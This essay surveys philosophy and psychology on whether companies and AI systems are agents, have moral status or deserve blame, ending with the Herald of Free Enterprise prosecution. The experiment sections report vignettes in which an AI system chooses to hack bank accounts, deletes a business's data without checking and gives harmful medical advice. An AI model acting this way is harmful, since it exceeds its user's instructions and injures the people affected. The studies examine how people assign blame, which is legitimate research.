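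Silver expects the practical results to be modest, because a company may care about securing its assets and rewarding its shareholders, and not about life or autonomy as we do. Leffler objects that we treat companies worse than people, not just differently. Leffler also points out that there are risks on both sides, since companies could do us more harm if we owed them more concern. Leffler adds that being very unlike us is normally evidence against consciousness, as it is with rocks. The comparison with rocks is not quite fair to Silver, because companies pursue ends and answer questions, and rocks don't.

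Silver's argument applies at least as strongly to AI systems. Anyone who says that a machine can be responsible because it has the right functional states should explain why it doesn't also have the functional states that matter for moral status. But while a conscious company would be hard to recognise because it is so unlike us, an unconscious AI system that had learned from human writing could easily seem conscious. The reasons for denying that companies are conscious also may not apply to machines. Bryce Huebner, quoted by Leffler, suggests that experience may require faster and richer connections than people in an organisation have with one another. The parts of a computer do not have that limitation. So someone could reasonably be more confident that a company feels nothing than that an advanced AI system feels nothing.

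Lovett and Riedener, in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, start from the observation that organisations appear to have some moral claims and not others. If you promise Oxford University to set up a graduate programme and then do nothing, you seem to have wronged the university. If an orphanage gave you a happy childhood, you seem to owe it some gratitude when it runs short of money. But Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and Standard Oil had no right to life that should have stopped the government from breaking it up.

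Lovett and Riedener deny that we owe these things only to the organisation's members. The people who cared for you at the orphanage may have left years ago, yet you still seem to owe the orphanage gratitude. The staff may also have only done their jobs, so that you owe none of them any special gratitude. And if you break your promise to Oxford, you cannot make up for it by giving its professors wine.

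Lovett and Riedener also reject the idea that the organisation has these claims because of its own nature. If being an agent is enough for moral claims, Goldman Sachs should have the vote as well. If claims require welfare, and welfare requires consciousness, organisations have no claims at all. Lovett and Riedener find it arbitrary to say that agency is enough for claims about promises and gratitude, while rights to vote and to live require welfare, because breaking up a company interferes with its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

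Their own explanation is that organisations only appear to have claims. On the theory they adopt, you have a claim on someone if you have a legitimate interest in what they do that is strong enough to give them a duty. People have an interest in taking part willingly in successful group action, such as running a good restaurant with friends. Breaking a promise to an organisation makes it harder for it to succeed, which harms its members' interest. Giving Goldman Sachs a vote might also benefit some of its members, but everyone else has a stronger interest in those members not having extra influence over the law.

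This explanation weakens Leffler's use of our intuitions about political rights. We may be right to deny companies the vote because of how it would affect everyone else, whatever the moral status of companies. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that somebody could copy a thousand times overnight. Even if each copy were conscious, giving each one a vote would let whoever made the copies decide the election.

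On Lovett and Riedener's view, we owe an unconscious AI system even less than we owe a company. If you promise an AI agent that negotiates for Oxford that you will deliver a report by October, you owe the report because people at Oxford are relying on it. The AI agent has no claim of its own. Suppose instead that an AI tutor belonging to no organisation taught you mathematics and changed your life. Lovett and Riedener think that when the qualities that make something valuable have benefited you, you have reason to want it to keep them, whether it is an orphanage, a novel or the Grand Canyon. You might therefore have reason to want the tutor to survive. But if it feels nothing and nobody else has a stake in its success, you would not wrong anyone by letting its owner switch it off.

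## Mulgan's possible futures and the comparison of corporations with powerful AI

In *Corporate agency and possible futures* (2018), the moral philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that we need a "temporally robust" account of corporate agency, whereas philosophers usually test their accounts against companies that exist now. A temporally robust account would help future people cope with powerful corporate groups in a range of credible futures. These futures need not be likely. Mansell and colleagues, who edited the journal issue containing the paper, describe them as futures that no one can be certain will not happen.

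The method fits Mulgan's wider moral theory. Rule utilitarians judge actions by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. Mulgan (2017) objects that current versions of this theory do not accommodate the distant future, and asks instead what moral code we should teach the next generation. That code could include ideas about what companies are and what we owe them. Since we don't know which future the next generation will face, the choice of ideas should take into account how they would work in bad futures as well as good ones. Similarly, a building code for a region that may have earthquakes is a bad choice if the houses collapse in the first tremor, even if they are the most comfortable in calm years.

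### The broken future and the digital future

One of Mulgan's futures is a "broken world". Club of Amsterdam's *utilitarianism for broken future* (2010) describes it as a world where each generation is worse off than the last and some regions are uninhabitable. Archer's review of Mulgan's book on this future, *Ethics For A Broken World by Tim Mulgan*, adds that the climate is too chaotic to supply everyone's basic needs, and that people living today broke the world. Mulgan imagines a philosophy class there studying texts from our age of affluence, as we study the political philosophers of the past. The students would notice how much our ideals depend on our circumstances.

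They might notice, for example, that we assume there is enough for everyone. We think the electricity company should not have cut off a man on a ventilator, partly because it could have kept him connected at little cost. If a city has power for only half its ventilators, somebody has to decide which ones to switch off. A company with no regard for the people who depend on it is much more dangerous in that position than it is today.

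The students would also have trouble finding anyone to blame for their climate. The executives of the 2020s would be dead, though some of the oil companies might still exist, perhaps after several mergers. A theory that blames only individuals would be of little use to them. Mansell and colleagues summarise a theory by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis that might help. It holds that a present company is the same criminal as a past one if and only if it still has the organisational shortcoming that led to the crime. On this view, an oil company couldn't escape responsibility for its past by merging and changing its name, but it could by correcting the shortcoming.

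In the other future, digital beings have replaced flesh-and-blood humans, so we can no longer assume that a company includes humans who could feel guilty about what it does or refuse to take part. If the digital beings feel nothing, companies might go on trading with one another and growing richer without anyone being better off. A theory of corporate agency could protect human beings only if people applied it earlier, while they could still decide which groups to trust with power.

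### Moralised extreme collectivism

Mulgan concludes that only the account he calls "moralised extreme collectivism" is temporally robust. It is collectivist because it treats some groups as agents in their own right, extreme because it grants those groups full moral personhood, and moralised because only groups "reliably disposed to respond appropriately to moral reasons" qualify. According to Mansell and colleagues, Mulgan would deny that other groups are agents at all. His example of moral unreliability is business corporations' disproportionate contribution to climate change.

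Most other theories of group agency, including Pettit's, have no such moral test. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* calls theories like his "procedural collectivism" because they ground a group's agency in its rational procedures for making decisions. A ruthless company can be excellent at making rational decisions. List requires a capacity for moral judgment only for blame, not for agency, so his view and Mulgan's differ most over companies that could respond to moral reasons but usually don't.

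| Type of company | List's view | Mulgan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably responds to moral reasons | An agent that can deserve blame | An agent, responsible, and a full moral person |
| Could respond to moral reasons but usually ignores them | An agent that can deserve blame | Not an agent |
| Has no way of judging its options morally | An agent that cannot deserve blame | Not an agent |

The most plausible reason to deny that a company in the second row is an agent, rather than call it a bad one, is political. If future people inherit the idea that every well-organised group is an agent like them, powerful companies will find it easier to claim the rights of agents. A theory that doesn't count dangerous groups as agents would deprive them of that argument.

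But Garthoff's view gives the same protection and is less drastic. On this view, companies have obligations but no moral standing, so future people could hold a ruthless company to its duties without granting it any rights. That seems better for the students in the broken world than a theory on which the company had no duties.

Full personhood for well-behaved companies is also hard to accept. *Zombies Incorporated* argues that we don't owe companies the kind of moral concern we owe one another, and most of its examples seem just as convincing if the company is decent. If a warehouse is on fire, you should save the night watchman before the records the company needs to survive, however honest the company has been. Mulgan could reply that a company that responded appropriately to moral reasons would agree, and that it would put the watchman first and wouldn't campaign for a vote. It would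 then be fairly safe to give such companies personhood, but it would be unclear what they would gain from it.

### Whether the view excuses the worst companies

If only agents can deserve blame, and a ruthless oil company isn't an agent, then it deserves no more blame than a flood does. Only companies that reliably respond to moral reasons would be open to blame, and only for their occasional lapses.

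A milder version of this problem affects more familiar theories. Mansell and colleagues describe an argument by the philosopher Garrath Williams against the common view that agents are less responsible if they are less able to respond to moral reasons. That view implies that a company with second-rate executives and weak regulators is less responsible for its misdeeds, because its managers couldn't see that better options were available. On Mulgan's view, a bad enough company would have no responsibility at all.

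A defender of Mulgan could say that the blame falls on people instead. In the same journal issue, Tobey Scharding argues on Kantian grounds that we should hold only individuals responsible for corporate wrongdoing, and applies this to the scandal at Wells Fargo, a bank whose staff opened bogus accounts. This approach is promising for a bank, where investigators can ask who set the sales targets and who opened the accounts, but less so for harms that build up from huge numbers of small acts. Stephanie Collins's example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic to which each person contributes a negligible amount. Climate change, which Mulgan uses to illustrate unreliable groups, is a similar harm. List argues that recognising groups as responsible can help to avoid gaps in responsibility, so denying their agency might reopen them.

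A better defence is that "excuse" is the wrong word, because treating a company as something that can't be blamed is in some ways harsher than blaming it. We don't blame a dam that is about to burst, but we don't give it a fair hearing either. People who regarded an oil company in the same way could break it up or seize its assets without asking whether it deserved that. Courts could still make it pay, because paying doesn't require fault.

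It still gives up one useful way of getting companies to change, which is to demand explanations and apologies from them. Nobody demands these from a dam. Williams argues that we should think about what holding an agent responsible involves in practice. On his account, regulation creates a shared understanding that some conduct is unacceptable, which enables companies to behave acceptably. This means treating companies as responsible before they are reliable. Mulgan could answer that the prospect of personhood gives companies a reason to improve, but a very bad company has little to gain from a slight improvement that leaves it far below the standard for personhood.

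### Who decides which groups are reliable

Somebody has to decide which groups meet the standard, and a good record is limited evidence, because past behaviour is the poorest guide in the futures that make reliability so important. A water company that has treated its customers well through fifty years of plentiful rain may behave quite differently in a drought.

The power to decide which groups meet Mulgan's standard would also be easy to abuse. The standard applies to corporate groups, which presumably include trade unions, churches and campaigning charities as well as oil companies. A government that disliked a union could declare it morally unreliable, and the union would lose its recognised ability to act at all, not just a licence. A rich company could lobby the certifiers. List's proposal for high-stakes settings is safer in this respect, because a regulator can refuse to let a company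 run ferries without denying that it is an agent, and the company can still challenge the decision in court.

One could extend Mulgan's test from corporate groups to AI systems, though he does not appear to do so. An AI system would then be a full moral person if it reliably responded to moral reasons, and otherwise would not be an agent. The worry about excusing the guilty is smaller for AI systems than for corporations, because if a system is not an agent, its developer and operator are the obvious people to hold responsible. Denying its agency might even help, by stopping them from blaming the software.

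Certification is a greater worry. *Governing AI through character*, a study of what Anthropic has published about its Claude models, finds that the company controls most of the process by which anyone judges the models' character. Anthropic selects the inputs, defines the comparisons and interprets the results. The study also finds that the more people treat Claude as capable of judgment, the more they can evaluate its conduct as character, and the more Anthropic measures that character, the more authority it can claim over the model's judgment. If moral personhood depended on such evaluations, a developer could create persons by having its systems pass its own tests. An independent examiner would help, but would still have to infer from a limited number of tests how a system will behave in situations nobody has thought of.

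### Usefulness and truth

Moralised extreme collectivism might be false even if future people would be better off believing it. Villagers might keep their river cleaner if they believed that it punished polluters, but this benefit would not be evidence that the belief was true. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* describes the traditional approach, which defines agency by an entity's own capacities. On that approach, whether an oil company is an agent today cannot depend on what would help people a century from now.

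Mulgan could reply that moral personhood is a status that people confer, like legal adulthood. We set the age of majority at eighteen because that works reasonably well, and it would be strange to ask whether eighteen is the true age. In the abstract of his paper, Mulgan writes of personhood being "accorded", which fits this interpretation. If personhood is a status of this kind, the needs of future people are a good basis for deciding who gets it.

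Agency is different, because we use it to predict what things will do. Suppose a ruthless company owns the only reservoir in a dry region of the broken world. People who know that it wants to raise the price of water, and believes a rival pipeline would prevent this, can guess that it will try to stop the pipeline. Those who have learned to see the company as no more an agent than the weather will be less prepared for this. That is a problem even by Mulgan's own standard, since a theory meant to protect people from dangerous groups should help them anticipate what those groups will do.

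The consequences are also difficult to judge. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that it is a mistake to think of companies as moral agents, and that this mistake directly makes corporate social responsibility ineffective. It recommends treating the aims of corporate responsibility as political goals instead. If that is right, granting personhood to good companies might weaken people's control over companies in general. Like Mulgan, Tallant and Pouryousefi reason from practice to the reality of corporate agents, but they rely on how people already treat companies. Mulgan relies on how people would fare in circumstances nobody has seen, which is much harder to know.

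Mulgan's method is most convincing for choosing which rights to give companies. For that purpose, a combination of other views looks more robust than his own. Under this combination, future people could recognise any group as an agent if that helps to explain its behaviour, blame it if it could have responded to moral reasons, and make its rights depend on how it treats people.

### Companies as artificial creatures

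Mulgan wants to prevent a world dominated by groups that have no regard for human beings. Some people think we already live in such a world. How To Academy's *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AI's* (2023), which announces a talk by the political theorist David Runciman, says states and corporations are artificial entities that already rule the world and "may yet destroy us".

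The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers developed a version of this idea a decade earlier in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He considers the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots "very small", but argues that we already share the planet with artificial agents, namely corporations. He uses a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A corporation fits this definition. It stores some knowledge in databases and memos, but most in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its reasoning follows set business processes. In other cases, one person makes a decision and colleagues check it against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

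Even a thermostat satisfies the textbook definition of an agent, so meeting it shows nothing about blame. Kuipers has a more interesting argument. Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. This establishes that Apple was not Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers who defeated him. Kuipers accepts that the decision was the outcome of a political struggle among managers, but says that companies make decisions through such struggles, much as competing signals between neurons settle which of them fires. An individualist will answer that managers, unlike neurons, have opinions about what is being decided.

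Kuipers is more persuasive about where a company's goals come from. Companies that fail to gain and protect wealth tend to disappear, so the ones that survive behave as if they wanted to survive, whether or not anyone chose that aim. He notes that whether a robot has such a drive depends on its design. Companies also have no fixed lifespan and can benefit from compound interest for much longer than any person. He doesn't expect human extinction, but compares humans to chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of dying out but have little control.

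Kuipers still insists that companies are not persons, and prefers to call them "legal agents" rather than "legal persons". They feel no pain, fear or guilt, so he thinks they have no conscience. They are also much easier to create than people, and they can split, merge and own one another. People can hide by setting up a dummy company to take the responsibility. AI systems are also easy to create and change, although Kuipers doesn't discuss this. A developer can copy, alter or withdraw a model in an afternoon, which makes it hard to say which system should answer for something that happened last month.

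Kuipers hopes that companies can become good neighbours. He argues that the law allows this, though many people believe it doesn't because a Michigan court held in 1919 that directors must run a business primarily for its stockholders' profit. In his view, directors may consider other people too, as long as they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company with a lot of property in coastal cities could justify spending heavily on climate change. Courts also presume that directors act in the company's interest, which gives them considerable freedom.

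This would not satisfy Mulgan. A company that cares about the climate because it owns coastal property will stop caring when it sells the property. If directors can consider other people only when doing so eventually benefits shareholders, few ordinary for-profit companies are reliably disposed to respond to moral reasons. Under moralised extreme collectivism, most of the companies we know would then not be agents.

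Kuipers treats such companies as immature members of society. He places them near the bottom of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, at the stage where people avoid punishment and pursue their own interests. Individuals move up the scale, he says, when social pressure makes them feel shame and guilt. But he has already said that companies can't feel these things, so the pressure must work on the people inside them. Cardiff University's *Corporations* argues that people have the power to determine what companies do, and that treating corporate purpose as inevitable obscures this. Selection may still explain why most large companies pursue profit, even though the directors of any one of them could decide to do something else.

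### How far companies resemble a superintelligence

If companies are powerful artificial agents and people have more or less kept them under control, perhaps people could control a superintelligent AI in the same way. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examined this suggestion and agreed that companies are roughly agents and that they have the general intelligence of the people in them. He then asked how much more intelligent a company can be than a person.

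A company can know more than any one person. An engineer who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics can together design a rocket that neither could design alone. This makes the company's abilities broader, but not necessarily deeper in any one field. For problems that can't be divided up, such as finding a good strategy, a company can ask many people for ideas and choose the best. Miles modelled this by giving each person's idea a random quality, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Under those assumptions, the best idea improves with the number of people roughly as follows.

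| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

(Miles's own averages are lower, at about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation about half as large.) Each tenfold increase in people brings a smaller improvement than the one before. The model also overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be crucial. If someone at a company of Go experts had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it.

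The need to recognise good ideas limits a company less when it can test them cheaply. An online shop can keep a page design because it sells more shoes, even if nobody there knows why. But a company can't test a merger or a new reactor this way, so the judgment of the people in charge matters much more.

A thousand people can add up a long list of numbers quickly by taking a part each, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one. Companies can therefore do an enormous amount of work but still be slow to react to anything new. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them.

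AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, because they can do huge tasks that divide into pieces that people can handle, such as designing every part of a smartphone. They lack speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity.

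A comment published with the AISafety.info article objects that a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary people might imitate a greater mind and gain depth or even speed. The point about depth is reasonable in principle, because people with pencils could carry out any computation that a machine can, given enough time, and nobody has shown that existing companies are the best possible way to combine human minds. The point about speed seems wrong for any task whose steps must be done in sequence, because no step could be done faster than a person can do it.

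All these comparisons concern companies made up of people. Miles left out companies that use AI to keep the problem simple, but by 2026 that excludes a great many companies. If an electricity company lets AI agents decide which customers to disconnect, it can act on thousands of accounts before a regulator has read the first complaint. It also no longer has a clerk who might see "ventilator" on an account and call the customer.

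## Experiments on how people blame companies and AI systems

To study blame, psychologists give volunteers a short story in which something goes wrong, change one detail at a time, and ask how much blame each party deserves. The results suggest that people blame companies much as they blame individuals, and that many people also blame AI systems, though less consistently.

### A person, a company and a robot

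In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a person, a company and an AI system in a single story. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. In the story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company called Shill & Co. and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee, others that "Jarvis Ltd." was a subcontractor, and others that Jarvis was a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions".

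The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain made the fertiliser harmless. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally. Stuart and Kneer report no result for the question about intention.

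The table gives each factor's effect size as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. Values in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Judgment | Person, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | (0.001) | 0.189 | 0.018 |
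| Blame | 0.038 | 0.219 | (0.002) |
| Knowledge | (0.009) | 0.574 | (0.002) |
| Desire | (0.006) | 0.132 | (0.000) |

Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer had expected participants to blame the company less than the employee, but participants blamed the two almost equally in all four situations. Participants also attributed about as much knowledge to the company and the robot as to the employee. They might have meant this figuratively, so Stuart and Kneer showed them four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favor the cautious wordings any more for the robot than for the employee.

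The robot differed from the man and the company on blame mainly when people fell ill, in which case it received less than either. Surprisingly, it also received less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, whereas blaming a robot for a near miss has no drawback.

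That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because participants rated only Jarvis, not Shill & Co. or the robot's makers. The effect was also small. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The finding about companies looks firmer, although a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd. may be easier to picture as a person than a company with ten thousand employees.

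### Whether people think firms have feelings

People might blame a company and still think that nobody owes it anything. *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too* (Quintelier, 2022) reports five experiments on what people think companies are owed. In the first four, participants read about a grocery chain called Alpha that cared either about its suppliers, staff, customers and neighbours or about its financial performance. The fifth used a mock website for a supermarket called Loco.

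Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 to what extent the firm had emotions and consciousness and, in later experiments, feelings. From the third experiment on, they also rated its moral standing by answering questions such as how wrong it would be to harm the firm and whether it deserved compassion.

| Experiment | Participants | Feelings: caring firm / profit-seeking firm | Moral standing: caring firm / profit-seeking firm |
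|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 4.9 / 3.1 | Not measured |
| 2 | 89 | 4.1 / 3.1 | Not measured |
| 3 | 51 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 5.6 / 4.8 |
| 4 | 164 | 4.8 / 4.0 | 5.4 / 5.0 |
| 5 | 185 | 5.1 / 3.6 | 5.4 / 4.7 |

Quintelier's statistical analysis suggests that people give the caring firm more moral standing largely because they think it feels more. Like Garthoff, then, participants based moral standing on feeling, but they were much readier than he is to attribute feelings to firms. They may not have meant this literally. Someone who says it would be wrong to steal from Alpha might also be thinking of its owners. Quintelier checked a related possibility by asking participants about the employees' feelings. In the last two experiments, these explained part of the difference in moral standing, though less than the firm's supposed feelings did.

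Participants' answers about agency fit poorly with Mulgan's view that a ruthless company is not an agent. In the first experiment, they rated the profit-seeking firm 4.6 and the caring firm 4.8 for having intentions, free will and a mind of its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the fifth experiment found a clear difference, and it was small. Ordinary usage seems closer to List's view that a company can be an agent without being a good one.

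### AI agents, their users and their makers

Stuart and Kneer asked about an imaginary robot, and probably few of their participants had used anything like it. More recent experiments describe systems closer to those people now use. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about a popular AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In some versions, an ordinary user named Henry Brown orders the hacking. In others, he only asks the system to "generate money quickly" and it chooses hacking as the method. In still others, the system also chooses the goal of getting money. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments, the first with 50 people and the rest with about 160 each. Average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

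| Version of the story | Brown | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Brown asks for money and the AI system chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI system chooses hacking, and the developer skimped on safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

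When the AI system chose the crime, people blamed the system more than its user, but less than a human who made the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a man decided to hack the bank, the man's blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI system that made the same decision.

Adding a careless developer to the story reduced people's blame of Brown, even though the new version also said that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI system unsupervised. It hardly reduced their blame of the system. This is some evidence against Stuart and Kneer's explanation of the inverse outcome effect. If people blame a machine less because they are looking for a responsible human, adding the developer should have reduced their blame of the machine more than it did.

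Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible. But the developer in their experiments had always done something wrong, and hardly anyone thinks there is a gap when a developer ignores a known danger. A proper test would need a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution. Even that test would show only whether people perceive a gap, and they could be mistaken.

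In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 American students read about a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous cure for a cold. Several people who took the advice ended up in hospital, and one died. On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at 71 out of 100, the chatbot's at 49 and the patients' at 42. They disagreed sharply about the chatbot, and their most common ratings for it were 0, 50 and 100. Some apparently thought a chatbot couldn't be responsible for anything, while others held it completely responsible.

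Students with less experience of AI blamed the chatbot more. The quarter with the least experience gave it an average blame rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34, but experience made no clear difference to how they rated the company. Perhaps people will stop blaming AI systems as they get used to them. Most of these students rated their own experience as very low, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who use AI every day.

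In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the system, and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more inclined to blame the one in the story (the correlations were about 0.1).

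Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system, as an employee's share would.

Much of the increase in the user's and victim's shares is arithmetic, because the AI system's share had to go somewhere once it was off the list. Three jurors had all given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares to 12%, 47% and 41%, which slightly raised the victim's share but kept the proportions the same. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. In 26 of 95 answers,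 fault shifted towards the user or victim by more than scaling can explain. Some of these shifts may be ordinary changes of mind, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list. Even so, telling people that software can't be at fault evidently doesn't guarantee that they will blame the company behind it.

That is a little surprising, because earlier research by Valerie Hans, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

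### Whether blaming the AI system lets people off

If a manager at an electricity company tells an AI agent to reduce unpaid bills and the agent cuts off the power to a man's ventilator, the manager is in much the same position as Henry Brown. People might therefore blame the agent more than the manager. Experiments on people who work alongside AI give conflicting evidence about this.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. In the scenarios, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing indicated which member caused it. Participants rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that human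 member. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants' belief that AI systems have less freedom to act than people. They did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

A study of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, led by Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG, had a contrasting result. As Fortune (2026) reported, all participants assessed the same document, which contained several errors. Some believed it came from a human employee, some from an AI tool, and some from a named AI "employee". Those in the last group found fewer errors and tended to blame the AI rather than themselves.

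The two results may be compatible. Kropp's participants had a real document to check and a motive to excuse their own poor work, whereas Nyilasy's were judging an imaginary mistake. Calling the software an employee probably mattered too, since the label suggests that it has duties of its own. A subtler change of wording seems to have less effect. Petersen and Almor described the chatbot as acting in half their stories and as the company's instrument in the other half. In their statistical model, the first wording shifted some responsibility from the company to the chatbot, depending on the reader's experience with AI. But the chatbot's average was almost the same in both versions, and the company's was slightly higher when the chatbot was described as acting (72 versus 69), so this is weak evidence that wording protects companies.

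Studies of other settings disagree on whether people blame humans or machines more. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports that participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner, but notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found in two studies of independent humans and machines that breaking a rule increased blame equally for both. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 298 people judged a human or an AI therapist. Carro and Lagnado report that these participants blamed the two about equally.

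An agent's actions and degree of control seem to affect how much people blame it at least as much as what it is made of. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) fits this pattern, since people assigned more blame to other entities the less a driver or soldier had to do with the harm.

### What the findings prove

In these experiments, participants blamed Jarvis much more if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and blamed Brown much more if he chose the crime. This suggests that List's requirements of knowledge and control are part of the ordinary idea of blame, and that people apply them to companies and machines as well as to one another.

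The experiments can't show that any AI system meets those requirements, because participants are told that it does. They read that the robot "knows this", or that the AI system decided on the hacking "autonomously". Philosophers disagree about whether a real system knows or decides anything in the relevant sense, and testing more participants would not settle that disagreement.

It is also unclear what people mean by their ratings. PsyPost (2023) describes a study in which people rated AI driving assistants as partly responsible while regarding them mainly as tools. They may have meant only that the assistant helped cause the outcome. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. Someone who thinks worse of every chatbot because one misbehaved may be expressing distrust of the technology rather than blaming an individual agent for its choice.

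Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that people blame AI systems but deny that the systems can be responsible. They recommend treating this blame as a clue to what went wrong. If people complain that they didn't understand a system, its makers may have explained it badly. If they complain that they couldn't overrule it, the organisation using it may have given it too much authority. If they say it should never have allowed something, it has probably crossed a moral line that its designers should have respected. This is sensible advice whether or not machines can deserve blame. Their argument against machine responsibility is less persuasive. They say that AI systems optimise mathematical functions and not moral values. A functionalist would answer that this describes how a system works but doesn't settle what it can do, just as describing a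 person's neurons doesn't settle what the person can do.

Stuart and Kneer give a reason to take the public's judgments more seriously. They agree that people could be wrong to blame machines, but write that blame is "at root, a social phenomenon", and that the habit of blaming machines will eventually acquire moral and legal significance if it spreads. Responsibility may even be partly a practice, as etiquette is. If everyone in a country considers it rude to arrive early, then it is rude there, and a survey that shows this has found a fact about etiquette as well as an opinion. Tallant and Pouryousefi's argument that companies are agents because we trust them relies on a similar idea.

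The comparison with etiquette works better for the rules of blame than for their application. Our practice may well determine that ignorance is an excuse, but a whole town can be wrong about whether a particular clerk was ignorant. Our practice also includes changing our minds when we learn more, as when we stop blaming a driver after learning that he had a stroke at the wheel. So what people think once they understand how an AI system works should count for more than their first reaction to a story. Petersen and Almor's more experienced students blamed the chatbot less than the others did, but blamed the company about as much. That is only a correlation in a small group, but it is what we would expect if better information leads people to blame chatbots less while they continue to blame companies.

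## Legal cases against companies, including cases over their software

Participants in experiments blame a company about as readily as they blame a person. Judges and prosecutors have found it much harder to hold a company responsible, because a criminal court has to identify what the company itself did wrong. For most of the twentieth century, English courts could do this only by finding that someone near the top of the company was guilty. If the law struggles to hold companies responsible, legislators should be cautious about applying the same model to AI systems.

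### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that List uses to illustrate a responsibility gap, left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. The assistant bosun, who should have closed them, was asleep. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within two minutes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, says 193 people died, though the inquiry's report that September listed 188 confirmed deaths.

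The inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, found fault with the crew but also described the whole company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". No single person at the company was responsible for safety. The inquest jury found that 187 people had been unlawfully killed, and in 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial collapsed after 27 days, when the judge told the jury that there was not enough evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

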